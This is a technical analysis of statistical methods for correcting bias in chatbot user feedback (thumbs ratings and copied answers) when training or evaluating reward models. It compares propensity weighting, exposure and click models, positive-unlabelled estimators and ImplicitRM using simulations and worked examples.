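Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts, each with four language model answers that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory. They sampled 5,000 prompts, which gave 20,000 answers, and the clustering assigned 10,232 of them to 18 topics. The true satisfaction rate was 0.625.

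The clustering algorithm labelled the other 49% of answers as noise, and these were discarded because assigning them to a topic anyway would have been unreliable. A product team therefore can't treat the result as an average over all its traffic. If satisfaction were 0.625 in the half that was kept and 0.4 among the unusual prompts that were dropped, the overall rate would be about 0.52.

They then hid the scores and simulated ratings. Each topic got its own t, drawn evenly between 0.02 and 0.12, and its own k, between 1 and 10. Simulated users rated 16.7% of answers, far more than in most products. The methods differed mainly in what they assumed about who rates:

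| Method | Assumption | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive share of ratings | Raters are typical of all users | 0.262 | |
| Inverse weighting by topic | t = d within each topic | 0.379 | |
| Basic model | The same, with partial pooling | 0.364 | 0.331–0.395 |
| Three-number model | One p, one t and one d for all topics | 0.371 | 0.187–0.586 |
| Shared response rates | One t and one d, but p varies by topic | 0.847 | 0.832–0.860 |
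| Separate rates, weak priors | p, t and d all vary by topic | 0.300 | 0.140–0.527 |
| Separate rates, informative priors | The same, with t near 0.07 and k near 2.5 | 0.548 | 0.376–0.720 |

Inverse weighting counts each thumbs-up as several, with a higher count for topics where people rarely rate answers. When the response rate is the same throughout a topic, this is the same calculation as post-stratification. Reweighting therefore removed 12 of the 36 points of error, and pooling removed no more.

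The model with shared response rates has enough equations to determine its unknowns, but k varied between topics in the simulation. The model gave a narrow interval 22 points away from the true value. The model with separate rates and weak priors has only two counts per topic for three unknowns. This partly explains why its interval was much wider, though it still missed the true value.

Only the informative priors brought the interval over 0.625. Morandi and Viswanathan also changed the largest k that a topic could have. The errors, in percentage points, were:

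| Largest k | Positive share of ratings | Inverse weighting | Basic model | Informative priors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no bias within topics) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the informed model did worst of the seven methods. It probably over-corrected, to about 0.75, although Morandi and Viswanathan describe it as slightly under-correcting. Its prior assumes that dissatisfied users respond more often, which pushes the estimate up. A team that isn't sure its ratings lean negative could therefore make a nearly correct average much worse by using this model.

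In 50 repeats of the main setting, each with new response rates and ratings, the informed model's interval always contained the true value and the basic model's never did. But the informed model's intervals were wide, with a median width of 0.40. Asking 23 randomly chosen users whether they were satisfied would give an interval about as wide if they all replied, and asking 400 would give one about 0.10 wide.

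### Where the informative priors get their information

A prior is the distribution an analyst gives to an unknown quantity before looking at the data. Morandi and Viswanathan's prior for t centres on 7%, with about two thirds of its weight between 4% and 11%. Their prior for k centres on 2.5, with two thirds of its weight between 1.4 and 4.6. They set no informative prior on satisfaction, because an informative one would build the answer into the model.

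In the simulation, however, the prior for t supplies most of the information needed to estimate p. The simulator draws t uniformly between 0.02 and 0.12, so its mean is exactly 0.07. Ratings covered 16.7% of answers and 26.2% of them were positive, which makes the thumbs-up rate 4.4%. Dividing that rate by 0.07 gives p = 0.62, which is closer to the truth than the full model's 0.548 and requires no topics or thumbs-down ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan don't report this calculation, which also gives 0.62 when the largest k is 3 or 30.

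The prior for k is less accurate. Applying k = 2.5 to the overall counts gives 0.47, and the model's estimate lies between the two figures. The 50 repeats drew their response rates from the same distribution, so the prior for t was centred correctly every time. The repeats are good evidence that the model works when the prior for t is right, but they don't test the model when that prior is wrong. If real users were half as willing to press thumbs-up, the division would give 0.31.

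Morandi and Viswanathan say a team can read both priors off its dashboard without any labels. A dashboard shows the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, which mix satisfaction with willingness to respond. Suppose it shows 4% thumbs-up and 6% thumbs-down:

| | 80% satisfied | 50% satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfied users who rate (t) | 5% | 8% |
| Dissatisfied users who rate (d) | 30% | 12% |
| k | 6 | 1.5 |
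| Thumbs-up rate | 4% | 4% |
| Thumbs-down rate | 6% | 6% |

Both accounts fit the dashboard exactly. With a flat prior on satisfaction, Morandi and Viswanathan's two priors make 50% about 2.4 times as plausible as 80%. This ratio comes entirely from the priors. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves more generally that accumulating data identify the range of possible values, while the prior determines the probabilities within that range.

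In their discussion, they concede that turning a dashboard rate into a prior requires a guess about average satisfaction, but argue that the guess hardly matters. If satisfaction is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, a thumbs-up rate of 5% implies a t between 7% and 17%, and twice as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up implies a k between 0.9 and 4.7. Both ranges extend outside the central bands of their priors, although they say the ranges fit comfortably inside. The band for t ends at 11%, well below 17%, and the band for k starts at 1.4, above 0.9.

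The range of 0.3 to 0.7 is also too narrow. Morandi and Viswanathan call it wider than is reasonable for any commercial product, yet their paper opens with a deployed system whose corrected satisfaction was 83%. That figure comes from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), which shares an author with their paper and is an earlier disclosure of a correction system.

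Their recipe for a new product is to assume that satisfaction is about 50%, then centre t at twice the thumbs-up rate and k at the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. With these centres, the equations always give p = 0.5, regardless of the observed thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. The recipe therefore centres on 50% for BlenderBot 3, which received thumbs-up on 1.9% of messages and thumbs-down on 2.0%. The default priors would give conflicting estimates, since t = 0.07 implies 27% and k = 2.5 implies 70%. The crowdworkers' figure was 83%.

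Morandi and Viswanathan add that surveys of other industries found a ratio of negative to positive feedback between 1.5 and 6. If those surveys count ratings, their ratio reflects the same mixture as the dashboard. Even if they measure k, the range covers both columns of the table.

A team without better evidence can at least show how its estimate depends on k. For 4% thumbs-up and 6% thumbs-down:

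| k | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

In their limitations section, Morandi and Viswanathan similarly advise varying the centres of the priors and concluding that the data are too weak if the answer changes greatly within plausible bounds. They also recommend checking the estimate against a small set of answers that people have judged. If those answers are a random sample, the team can use them to estimate k instead of guessing it.

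### Monitoring an average over time

Changes in average satisfaction are easier to estimate than the average itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings from users of the chatbot Claude, warns that people may rate mostly very good and very bad conversations. It advises against comparing rates among rated conversations with those in general traffic, but treats trends within the ratings as informative.

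This is reasonable if k stays the same. Suppose thumbs-up rise from 4% to 5% of answers and thumbs-down fall from 6% to 5%. The odds of satisfaction, p/(1 − p), then increase by half for any constant k. Satisfaction rises from 50% to 60% if k is 1.5, and from 80% to 86% if k is 6. But if k falls from 6 to 4, satisfaction stays at 80%. That could happen if a redesign made the thumbs-down button harder to find. Morandi and Viswanathan expect response habits to carry over between versions of a model as long as the buttons stay the same, but a new model's tone or length could also affect who bothers to complain.

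Weighting by topic makes a monitored average easier to interpret because a burst of ratings on one topic no longer moves it. The separate topic estimates also show when the mix of questions has changed. If travel questions grew from 20% to 40% of the traffic in the earlier example, overall satisfaction would fall from 72% to 64% without any answer getting worse.

Morandi and Viswanathan also use the topic estimates to flag weak topics, those with a low estimate and a narrow interval. In their simulation, the informed model's estimates were close to the truth for most topics, with the largest errors where there were fewer than 30 ratings. The basic model was wrong for nearly every topic in which dissatisfied users responded more, and a team that relied on it could pick the wrong priorities. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied in each of two topics, but k is 2 in the first and 8 in the second.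 Their ratings will be 54% and 23% positive, and the team will try to fix the second topic even though users are equally satisfied with both.

None of these estimates can serve as the reward for a single response, because all responses to a prompt belong to the same topic and share one estimate. Training requires a model that scores each response separately, like the one Wang and colleagues use.

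Xu and colleagues' work on BlenderBot 3 shows how useful scores for individual messages can be. They trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs ratings and used it to label messages that nobody had rated. In tests with a small version of the chatbot, training on the users' ratings alone raised the share of good responses from 83.3% to 85.1%, while training on the reward model's labels raised it to 89.5%. The responses were judged by a second reward model rather than by people. Removing ratings from users who often disagreed with the first model's predictions raised that model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. This step filters out careless or hostile raters but doesn't correct for users who never rate.

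## Choosing among corrections developed for clicks and engagement

Search engines and recommender systems were trained on clicks long before chatbots were trained on copies. Researchers in those fields developed several corrections that score each item separately, which an average by topic can't do. A chatbot team can use most of them. The corrections differ mainly in how they obtain the propensity t, which is also the best guide to choosing among them. A team that can measure t, or change it in an experiment, often doesn't need a hidden-group model to infer it.

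### Propensity weights for ratings

Inverse propensity weighting counts each observed case 1/t times, so that it also stands in for similar cases that nobody observed. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate an answer, the estimate is

p = average over all cases of T × Y* / t

Here T is 1 if the user rated the answer, and the rating then reveals Y*. Suppose 100 users see an answer that satisfies 60 of them, and half of the satisfied users and half of the dissatisfied users rate it. The log contains 30 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Counting each rating twice gives 60 satisfied users and 40 dissatisfied ones. To train a reward model, a team multiplies the loss of each rated case by 1/t, which is 2 in this example, and leaves out the unrated cases.

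This works best when the team sets t itself, for example by requiring a rating from a random 5% of users. A hidden-group model then adds nothing. Otherwise the team must estimate t from the record of who rates. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Recommendation via Wasserstein Causal Balancing*, warn that a propensity model can fit such a record perfectly and still not remove the selection bias. They instead choose propensities that make the reweighted groups resemble each other. A simpler check is whether the weighted ratings have the same mix of topics, answer lengths and devices as the whole log.

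Doubly robust estimation adds a second safeguard. It starts from a model's prediction of satisfaction, m, and uses the ratings to correct it:

p = average over all cases of [m + T × (Y* − m) / t]

On average the result is right if either m or t is right. For the same 100 users, where the true t is 0.5 and the true p is 0.6:

| Assumed t | Prediction m | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
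| 0.5 (right) | 0.3 (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.6 (right) | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.3 (wrong) | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Both methods need to know T for every case, and a log of copies doesn't record it. A simple workaround is to enter every silence as a negative rating. Wang and colleagues did this when they adapted methods of this kind for their comparison with ImplicitRM. Suppose half of the 60 satisfied users copy the answer, so the log has 30 copies and 70 silences. Giving every case a weight of 2 produces 60 positives and 140 negatives, and the positive share is still 30%. Because the weight applies equally to all of an answer's cases, the best-fitting score for that answer remains f. A reward model flexible enough to fit answers A to D separately would therefore rank them in the same wrong order as before, whatever weights the team used.

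The doubly robust formula can do even worse. With the correct m of 0.6 and the correct t of 0.5, treating all 100 cases as rated gives 0.6 + (0.3 − 0.6)/0.5 = 0. Counting the 30 satisfied users who stayed silent as unsatisfied makes the prediction look 0.3 too high, and dividing by 0.5 doubles the mistaken correction.

### Propensity weights for copies

Saito and colleagues adapted the weights to clicks. Their loss for each case is

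(Y/t) × loss if satisfied + (1 − Y/t) × loss if dissatisfied

Bekker and colleagues recommend this same loss for retraining a classifier with fixed propensities. If a team knows t for each of the answers A to D, the method in effect divides each copy rate by its t, which gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 and restores the right order.

The price is noise. Saito and colleagues show that the variance of the loss grows with 1/t. For a single answer, each case contributes a variance of p(1/t − p) to the estimate of p. With p = 0.6, a team that wants a standard error of 0.02 needs:

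| t | Variance per case | Cases needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.24 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 2,100 |
| 0.1 | 5.64 | 14,100 |
| 0.01 | 59.6 | 149,000 |
| 0.001 | 600 | 1.5 million |

In a simulation with film ratings, propensity weighting beat the uncorrected model at every level of exposure bias, but its advantage shrank when the bias was severe because many propensities were close to zero.

The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces any t below a floor M with M. Saito and colleagues tried floors between 0.01 and 0.1. For an answer with p = 0.6 and t = 0.02, a floor of 0.1 cuts the variance per case from 29.6 to 1.2, but it also lowers the expected estimate from 0.6 to 0.12. Clipping also divides the copy rates of all answers with t below the floor by the same number, so it ranks these answers against each other by f, as if there were no correction, even though they need one most.

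A team also has to estimate the propensities. Saito and colleagues estimated them from popularity, setting t to the square root of the ratio of an item's clicks to the most popular item's clicks. That is reasonable for songs, since people come across popular songs more often, but it works poorly for chatbot answers. If a team grouped A and B as prose and C and D as code, the average copy rates would be 0.16 and 0.24, and the formula would make t only 1.2 times as high for code as for prose, when the true ratio is 3. Prose satisfies more users in this example, which partly hides how rarely satisfied users copy it. Answer C would still come first, and D would still beat B.

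Evidence from real users is mixed. Tested on randomly chosen songs in Yahoo's music data, Saito and colleagues' method scored 20% higher than an earlier model of exposure on a measure of the top five recommendations. Lin and colleagues later used the same data and found the method no better than a model with no correction (0.667 against 0.669 on a similar measure).

Doubly robust estimation doesn't work for copies because its formula contains the term T × m/t, and the log doesn't record T for silent users. A team could replace T with its average, t, but the term would then equal m and cancel the m at the start of the formula, leaving only Y/t. Without the prediction m, the formula no longer corrects for a wrong t.

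Weighting is the better choice when a team has good outside evidence about t, such as a random sample of ratings for each kind of answer, and t isn't tiny. Weighting doesn't estimate t, so there is no risk of confusing p with t.

### Hidden exposure

Recommender systems rarely know t, so many treat silence as weak evidence. The simplest method, weighted matrix factorisation, counts every unclicked item as a negative but gives it a low weight w. An item's score then tends towards f / (f + w(1 − f)). With f = 0.3, a weight of 0.29 gives the correct 0.6. But using the same weight for all items can't change their order, because the score always rises with f.

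*Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) lets the weight vary. Matrix factorisation describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and predicts preference from how well the lists match. The paper's version, ExpoMF, adds a hidden variable for whether the user came across the item. Users click according to preference if they were exposed to the item, and never click otherwise. In the paper's example, a New Yorker's never having visited a restaurant is evidence about their taste if the restaurant is in New York, but very weak evidence if it is in Las Vegas.

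ExpoMF treats a click as a number with random noise. *SamWalker++* (2020) restates the model with yes-or-no variables, which match the ones used here if t is the probability of exposure and p the probability that an exposed user clicks. (It also allows unexposed users a tiny click rate, such as 0.001, to make the model more robust.) The weight of an unclicked item is the probability that the user saw it:

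P(exposed, given no click) = t(1 − p) / (1 − pt)

This is also ImplicitRM's formula for the negative-active group. For 100 users with p = 0.7 and t = 0.4, ExpoMF would use the 28 clicks as positives and the other 72 users as negatives with a weight of 0.167 each, or 12 in total. The estimate is 28/(28 + 12) = 0.7, which matches p.

Saito and colleagues and Lin and colleagues call ExpoMF biased all the same, because it favours items that many people see. A short calculation shows how far this matters. If the weights are right, the expected loss for each case is

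t × [p × loss if satisfied + (1 − p) × loss if dissatisfied]

The bracket is the ideal loss, so ExpoMF targets the correct p for every case but weights each case by t. Saito and colleagues derive a different expression because they treat the exposure weight as the same whether or not the user clicked. In the example of 500 factual and 500 conversational answers, the factual ones would carry nine times the weight of the conversational ones. This harms a small model that can fit one kind of answer only by fitting the other less well, but it would harm a large reward model that can fit both much less.

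Lin and colleagues' model, ReCRec, removes this imbalance. It attributes a missing click to one of three causes: the user would have liked the item but didn't see it, saw it but disliked it, or didn't see it and wouldn't have liked it. ExpoMF learns taste only from users who probably saw the item, while ReCRec also learns from the two groups who didn't. For the 100 users above, ReCRec's targets add up to 70 positives and 30 negatives instead of 28 and 12, so the ratio is the same but every case counts once. ImplicitRM uses the same four groups as ReCRec, but replaces "saw the item" with "disposed to act".

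Lin and colleagues also prove that their loss, ReCRec, has much lower variance than a weighted one. A target between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, whereas the variance of Saito and colleagues' weights has no upper limit. With p = 0.6 and t = 0.1, the variance is 0.01 for ReCRec and 5.64 for weighting. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, ReCRec's variance was usually less than a tenth of the variance with weighting.

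This makes training steadier but doesn't add information to the log. ReCRec's target for a silent user in this case is 0.57, close to p, because the model computed it from its own estimate of p. If t is known and many users see the same answer, both methods estimate p as the copy rate divided by t, with the same standard error, as long as that ratio is below 1. The number of cases in the table above therefore applies to hidden-group models too. A team that knows t can still get the steadier training by replacing ImplicitRM's t network with the known values and fitting only p.

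On three real datasets, ReCRec beat the best earlier method by between 1% and 7%, depending on the dataset and measure. The datasets include ratings from randomised experiments, so this is fairly good evidence for recommender systems. But ReCRec's better-performing version ties exposure to popularity, and Liang and colleagues had earlier found that performance was highly sensitive to how they set the prior probability of exposure.

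### When the user has certainly seen the answer

If T stands for exposure and a user is known to have seen an item, then T = 1 and Y = Y*, so a lack of feedback is a true negative. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Biased Continuous Feedback* (2023) uses this idea to treat items that users were shown but didn't interact with as negatives.

The shortcut fails for a log of copies. A user who has read an answer to the end may like it and still have no reason to copy it. With both factors in the model,

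f = s × p × t

where s is the probability that the user saw the answer and t is the propensity of satisfied users who saw it. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers, 200 users leave before the answer appears, and 240 of the rest copy it. If the product logs which answers reached the screen, the team can drop the 200 cases and find a copy rate of 0.30 among the other 800. This removes s entirely. It leaves p × t = 0.30, the same problem as before. (If impatient users differ in taste from patient ones, the 800 describe only the patient ones.)

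An exposure model is still the right tool where people mostly stay silent because they haven't seen something, such as the tenth source in a list or the end of a very long answer. It also suits interfaces where a satisfied user has to act. If a code editor's suggestion disappears unless the programmer accepts it, not accepting a suggestion they have clearly read is decent evidence of dissatisfaction. In ordinary conversation, a satisfied reader doesn't have to act.

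### Ranked lists and random swaps

Users of a search engine click the top results more often, partly because they look there first. Click models for ranked lists write the click rate as

f = examination × relevance

Examination depends on the position, and relevance depends on the query and the document. This is p × t with the strong restriction that t depends only on where the item appears.

The restriction makes experiments informative. Suppose a chatbot shows two drafts, one above the other. Draft A gets a copy rate of 0.40 at the top, and draft B gets 0.25 below it. The team then swaps the drafts for a random sample of users, and A's rate at the bottom is 0.20. The lower position halves A's rate, so under the restriction it must halve B's too. B would therefore get 0.50 at the top, which makes it the better draft. The team can rank the drafts without guessing t, although the experiment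 gives p only up to a common scale.

Teams can also estimate both examination and relevance from ordinary logs, using expectation-maximisation or two neural networks trained together, if items have appeared at different positions. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition. It uses a graph with a point for each position, where two points are joined if the same item, or items with identical features, appeared at both. The log determines relevance up to a common scale if and only if a path links every pair of points. If every item shown in third place has appeared only there, for example, low examination of that position and low relevance of those items would produce the same clicks.

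The theorem covers any factor that influences clicking, not only position. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a dataset in which every case has its own unique factor. A model that scores every item as perfectly relevant can then fit the clicks exactly by attributing all the variation to examination. The same situation arises in ImplicitRM because its t network takes the same embedding as input as its p network, so each distinct response is a separate point in the theorem's graph, with no lines between points.

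Chen and colleagues propose two repairs for a graph in pieces. One is to swap an item from one piece into another. A single well-chosen swap joins two pieces, so a team with five separate pieces needs only four. The noise in the comparison is proportional to

1/f₁ + 1/f₂ − 2

where f₁ and f₂ are the item's click rates at the two positions. An item with rates of 0.40 and 0.20 gives 5.5, and one with 0.04 and 0.02 gives 73, so the second would need 13 times as many showings. Popular items are therefore the best ones to swap. The other repair is to merge two positions and assume that people examine them equally often, which costs nothing but introduces an error if the assumption is wrong.

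A team can link feedback on chatbot answers from phone and desktop, or from large and small copy buttons, because the same answer can appear in both settings. It can't link prose and code this way, because converting an answer from one to the other makes it a different answer. Merging the two would assume that t is equal for both.

A popular variant adds the two factors instead of multiplying them. In a two-tower model, one network scores relevance, another scores the effect of position or device, and the sum passes through an S-shaped curve to give the click probability. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, prove that such a model needs only similar items, not identical ones, to appear at different positions, provided that the relevance score changes smoothly with the features. The result is approximate and improves as the items become more alike. This suits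 chatbots, which seldom write the same answer twice but often write similar ones for phone and desktop users.

Adding scores can overestimate click rates when some users never act. Suppose a lower position cuts an average item's click rate from 0.50 to 0.12. An additive model would still predict a rate of 0.93 there for an excellent item that gets 0.99 at the top. But if three quarters of users never look that far down, the true rate can't exceed 0.25. When many users never copy anything, multiplying p × t is therefore more believable.

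Hager and colleagues tried to explain why two-tower models got worse as the search system that had collected the clicks got better. They conclude that a good system does no harm if the model describes users correctly and the data are sufficient to determine its parameters. If the model's errors are related to where the system places items, however, those placements amplify the bias. They suggest reweighting the data to compensate for items appearing more at some positions than others. A chatbot team faces the same risk if its product sends difficult questions to a stronger model that writes longer answers. Errors in estimating how length affects copying would then look like differences in quality.

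Click models are preferable to hidden-group models when a product shows several drafts, sources or suggestions and the team can randomise their order. Randomising the order is impossible when the product shows only one answer.

### A constant labelling rate

Positive-unlabelled risk estimators need only one number from outside the log. They assume that every satisfied user has the same chance c of acting, so that the share of satisfied users is π = f/c. The total loss is then

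π × (average loss of the copied answers as positives) + (average loss of all answers as negatives) − π × (average loss of the copied answers as negatives)

The last term removes the satisfied users whom the middle term wrongly included as dissatisfied. In the first version of the 1,000 answers, with 300 copies and c = 0.5, π is 0.6. The formula gives the correct counts of 600 positives and 1,000 − 600 = 400 negatives. Saito and colleagues describe their estimator as an extension of this one, and setting t = c in their loss gives the same result.

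If a large network memorises the copied answers, it can raise their scores towards 1, which makes the subtracted loss grow without limit. The total loss then falls below zero although the model has learned nothing useful. Non-negative versions prevent this by keeping the estimated loss on dissatisfied cases at or above zero. Saito and colleagues' loss has the same weakness with cross-entropy, but their experiment on real data used squared error, which stays bounded.

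These estimators assume that satisfied users act at a constant rate, c. Wang and colleagues object that the estimators treat every silent user as equally likely to have been satisfied, but that is a stronger assumption than they need. If c = 0.5, the probability that a silent user was satisfied is 0.82 for an answer that satisfies users with probability p = 0.9, and 0.18 for one with p = 0.3. Wang and colleagues' simulation keeps c constant within each dataset, so a violation of the estimators' assumption can't explain why ImplicitRM scored higher there.

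The condition fails in a real log that mixes factual questions with conversation. Where it holds, f already ranks the answers correctly, so the method is most useful when the level of p matters, for example when a team adds a brevity or safety score to the reward. Estimating one constant from a few hundred ratings is far easier than fitting a second network, and a team can estimate a separate c for each visible group if one constant doesn't fit the ratings.

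### Mistaken feedback

None of the methods so far allows for many misclicks or hostile copies, apart from the small click rate in *SamWalker++*. In March 2026 Wang and other researchers proposed CausalRM, which combines propensity weights with a correction for mistaken feedback. For a log of copies, a single formula can combine the two corrections. It comes from solving the earlier equation for accidental copies, in which dissatisfied users copy at rate e, for p:

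p = (f − e) / (t − e)

In the earlier example of conversational answers, p was 0.6, t was 0.1 and e was 0.02, so f is 0.068. Dividing f by t alone gives 0.68, while the full formula gives the correct 0.6. But the full formula requires two outside numbers, and the result is sensitive to both. If the team believed e was 0.04, it would estimate p as 0.47, which is further from the true value than the 0.68 it would get by ignoring mistakes. As t approaches e, satisfied and dissatisfied users copy at nearly the same rate, so the denominator approaches zero and the estimate becomes useless.

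Ratings can also contain mistakes. Suppose one user in ten presses the wrong button. A thumbs-up should then count as 1.125 satisfied users and a thumbs-down as −0.125. If 30 satisfied and 20 dissatisfied users rate an answer, the log will contain 29 thumbs-up and 21 thumbs-down on average, and the corrected number of satisfied users is 29 × 1.125 − 21 × 0.125 = 30. Weighting each rating by 1/t then extends the result to users who didn't rate.

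*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives losses for reward models and for direct preference optimisation that allow for wrong labels in preference data. These losses don't by themselves correct the selection bias that comes from missing labels. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a different method, also called CausalRM, which tries to stop reward models from favouring answers that are merely long or that flatter the user. That may help with a log in which users copied long answers more often, but it doesn't estimate which users gave no feedback.

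### Comparison of the methods

The choice depends first on whether the team can randomise something. If it can ask a random sample of users for ratings, it should do that and then either use weights or fix t in a hidden-group model. If it can shuffle positions, a click model will recover the order of the items. If it can do neither, it can fall back on a hidden-group model with both parts unknown.

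| Method | Data needed | Key assumption | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse propensity weighting | Ratings, and t for each case | Raters resemble non-raters with the same t and features | Returns f if silence is entered as a negative |
| Doubly robust estimation | Ratings, t and a prediction of p | Either t or the prediction is right | Loses its second safeguard with copies alone |
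| Weighting adapted to copies | Copies, and t for each case | t is right and not close to zero | Very noisy for rare feedback; clipping restores the order of f |
| ExpoMF and ReCRec | Clicks, and outside information about exposure | Silence is due to not seeing the item or to dislike | Mistakes satisfied readers who don't act for dissatisfied ones |
| Click models | Clicks on items that change position | Examination depends on position, not on the item | Can't compare items in unconnected parts of the data |
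| Positive-unlabelled risk estimators | Copies and one labelling rate | All satisfied users are equally likely to act | Overrates kinds of answer that people readily copy |
| Weighting with a noise correction, as in CausalRM | Feedback, t and error rates | Both t and the error rates are right | Unstable when t is close to the error rate |
| ImplicitRM | Copies only | The networks happen to separate p from t | Predicts copies well with the wrong p |

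## Testing whether the correction worked

A model can predict copies well with the wrong p, so a test needs cases where the user's satisfaction is already known. Wang and colleagues take such cases from public datasets of rated answers. They turn each rating into a label, satisfied or dissatisfied, and simulate a log of copies from the labels. Then they train reward models on the simulated log and compare the models' scores for held-out answers with the true labels.

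### Accuracy on three rated datasets

They used HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. The PKU-SafeRLHF labels come from ratings of how severe the potential harm is, so "satisfied" there means something closer to "safe". They compared ImplicitRM with 15 other methods, including the naive one that treats silence as dissatisfaction. The table gives R² and the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a score and the 0 or 1 it should predict:

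| Method | HelpSteer R² | UltraFeedback R² | PKU R² | HelpSteer error | UltraFeedback error | PKU error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 | 0.391 | 0.349 | 0.289 |
| SDR | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 | 0.398 | 0.305 | 0.177 |
| NNPU | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 | 0.269 | 0.202 | 0.128 |
| LaGAM | 0.232 | 0.465 | 0.754 | 0.346 | 0.249 | 0.147 |
| SelectMix | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 | 0.262 | 0.168 | 0.142 |
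| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 | 0.292 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

SDR is a doubly robust method from *StableDR* (2022). NNPU is the non-negative version of the positive-unlabelled risk estimator, LaGAM is a newer positive-unlabelled method, and SelectMix is a method for training when some labels are wrong.

ImplicitRM has the highest R² on all three datasets, beating the next-best method by 0.03 to 0.05. SelectMix has a lower absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, but this matters little because absolute error favours overconfident scores when labels are 0 or 1. If an answer satisfies 70% of users, a model that returns 0.7 has an average absolute error of 0.42, while a model that returns 1 has an error of 0.3. R² depends on squared error, which is lowest when the model returns 0.7.

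Treating silence as dissatisfaction isn't the worst choice either. Plain propensity weighting scored 0.055 on HelpSteer, lower than the naive method, probably because the researchers entered every silence as a negative rating.

### How much of the gain is a matter of scale

The simulation shows a fixed share α of satisfied cases as copies. A naive model that fitted this log perfectly would return α × p, which puts every answer in the right order but makes every score too low. R² counts the low scores as errors. Suppose a share q of answers satisfy their users, and a model with correctly scaled scores would have an R² of S. A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows that multiplying its scores by α lowers R² to

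S − (1 − α)² × (q/(1 − q) + S)

This explains much of the naive method's low R². On UltraFeedback, Wang and colleagues report that ImplicitRM's R² is about 0.65 higher than the naive method's when α is 0.1. Their published errors imply that q is about 0.3 or 0.7. With q = 0.3 and S between 0.3 and 0.5, the wrong scale alone would produce a gap of 0.59 to 0.75. At α = 0.9, when few positives are missing, the reported gap is 0.10, and scale accounts for only about 0.01 of it. So ImplicitRM also has some other advantage.

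A fairer baseline would divide the naive scores by α. NNPU is close to this baseline because it assumes a constant labelling rate. It closes more than 80% of the gap between the naive method and ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and 40% of the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF.

### What the simulated users do

In the simulation, the researchers start with a copy for every satisfied case and then hide copies at random until only the share α remains visible, so every satisfied case has the same chance of showing up as a copy.

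So t equals α for every response, regardless of its length or content. This "selected completely at random" assumption leaves out the contrast between factual answers and conversation that Wang and colleagues give as their reason for developing ImplicitRM.

The experiments therefore test only half of what ImplicitRM is meant to do. They show that it works well when satisfied users stay silent at random, but they can't show whether it works when the propensity differs between responses, because the data contain no such differences.

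### What the ablations can show

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a method to see how much it contributes. Wang and colleagues tried two. One sets the probability of the positive-passive group to zero, so that no silent user can have been satisfied. The other freezes the propensity network so that it can't learn. These are the R² values:

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
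| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| No satisfied silent users | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
| Frozen propensity network | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Freezing the network lowers R² by 30% on HelpSteer and 18% on PKU-SafeRLHF (the paper's text gives 12.8% for the latter, which doesn't match its table). The researchers conclude that propensities vary across samples. But in their simulation, the only propensity that affects the log is uniform by construction, so the drop must have another cause.

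The most likely explanation is that the frozen network's values are at the wrong level. An untrained network of this kind usually returns values near 0.5. If α is 0.3, an answer with p = 0.9 has a copy rate of 0.27, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.54 instead of 0.9. If α is 0.8, answers with p = 0.9 and p = 0.7 have copy rates of 0.72 and 0.56. Both are above 0.5, so the model pushes both estimates towards 1 and the difference between them is lost. An untrained network's values also vary slightly and arbitrarily between answers, which adds noise.

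A more informative ablation would replace the propensity network with the constant α. If the constant did as well as the full method, the network would be unnecessary on these datasets. The constant should do as well, given how the researchers made the data.

The other ablation assumes that no silent user can be satisfied, so every silent case belongs to the negative-active or the negative-passive group. The researchers say they rescale the probabilities of these two groups to add up to 1, so the target for p is 0. The target and the loss for p are then identical to the naive method's. Puzzlingly, the variant still reaches 0.446 on UltraFeedback, while the naive method gets 0.146.

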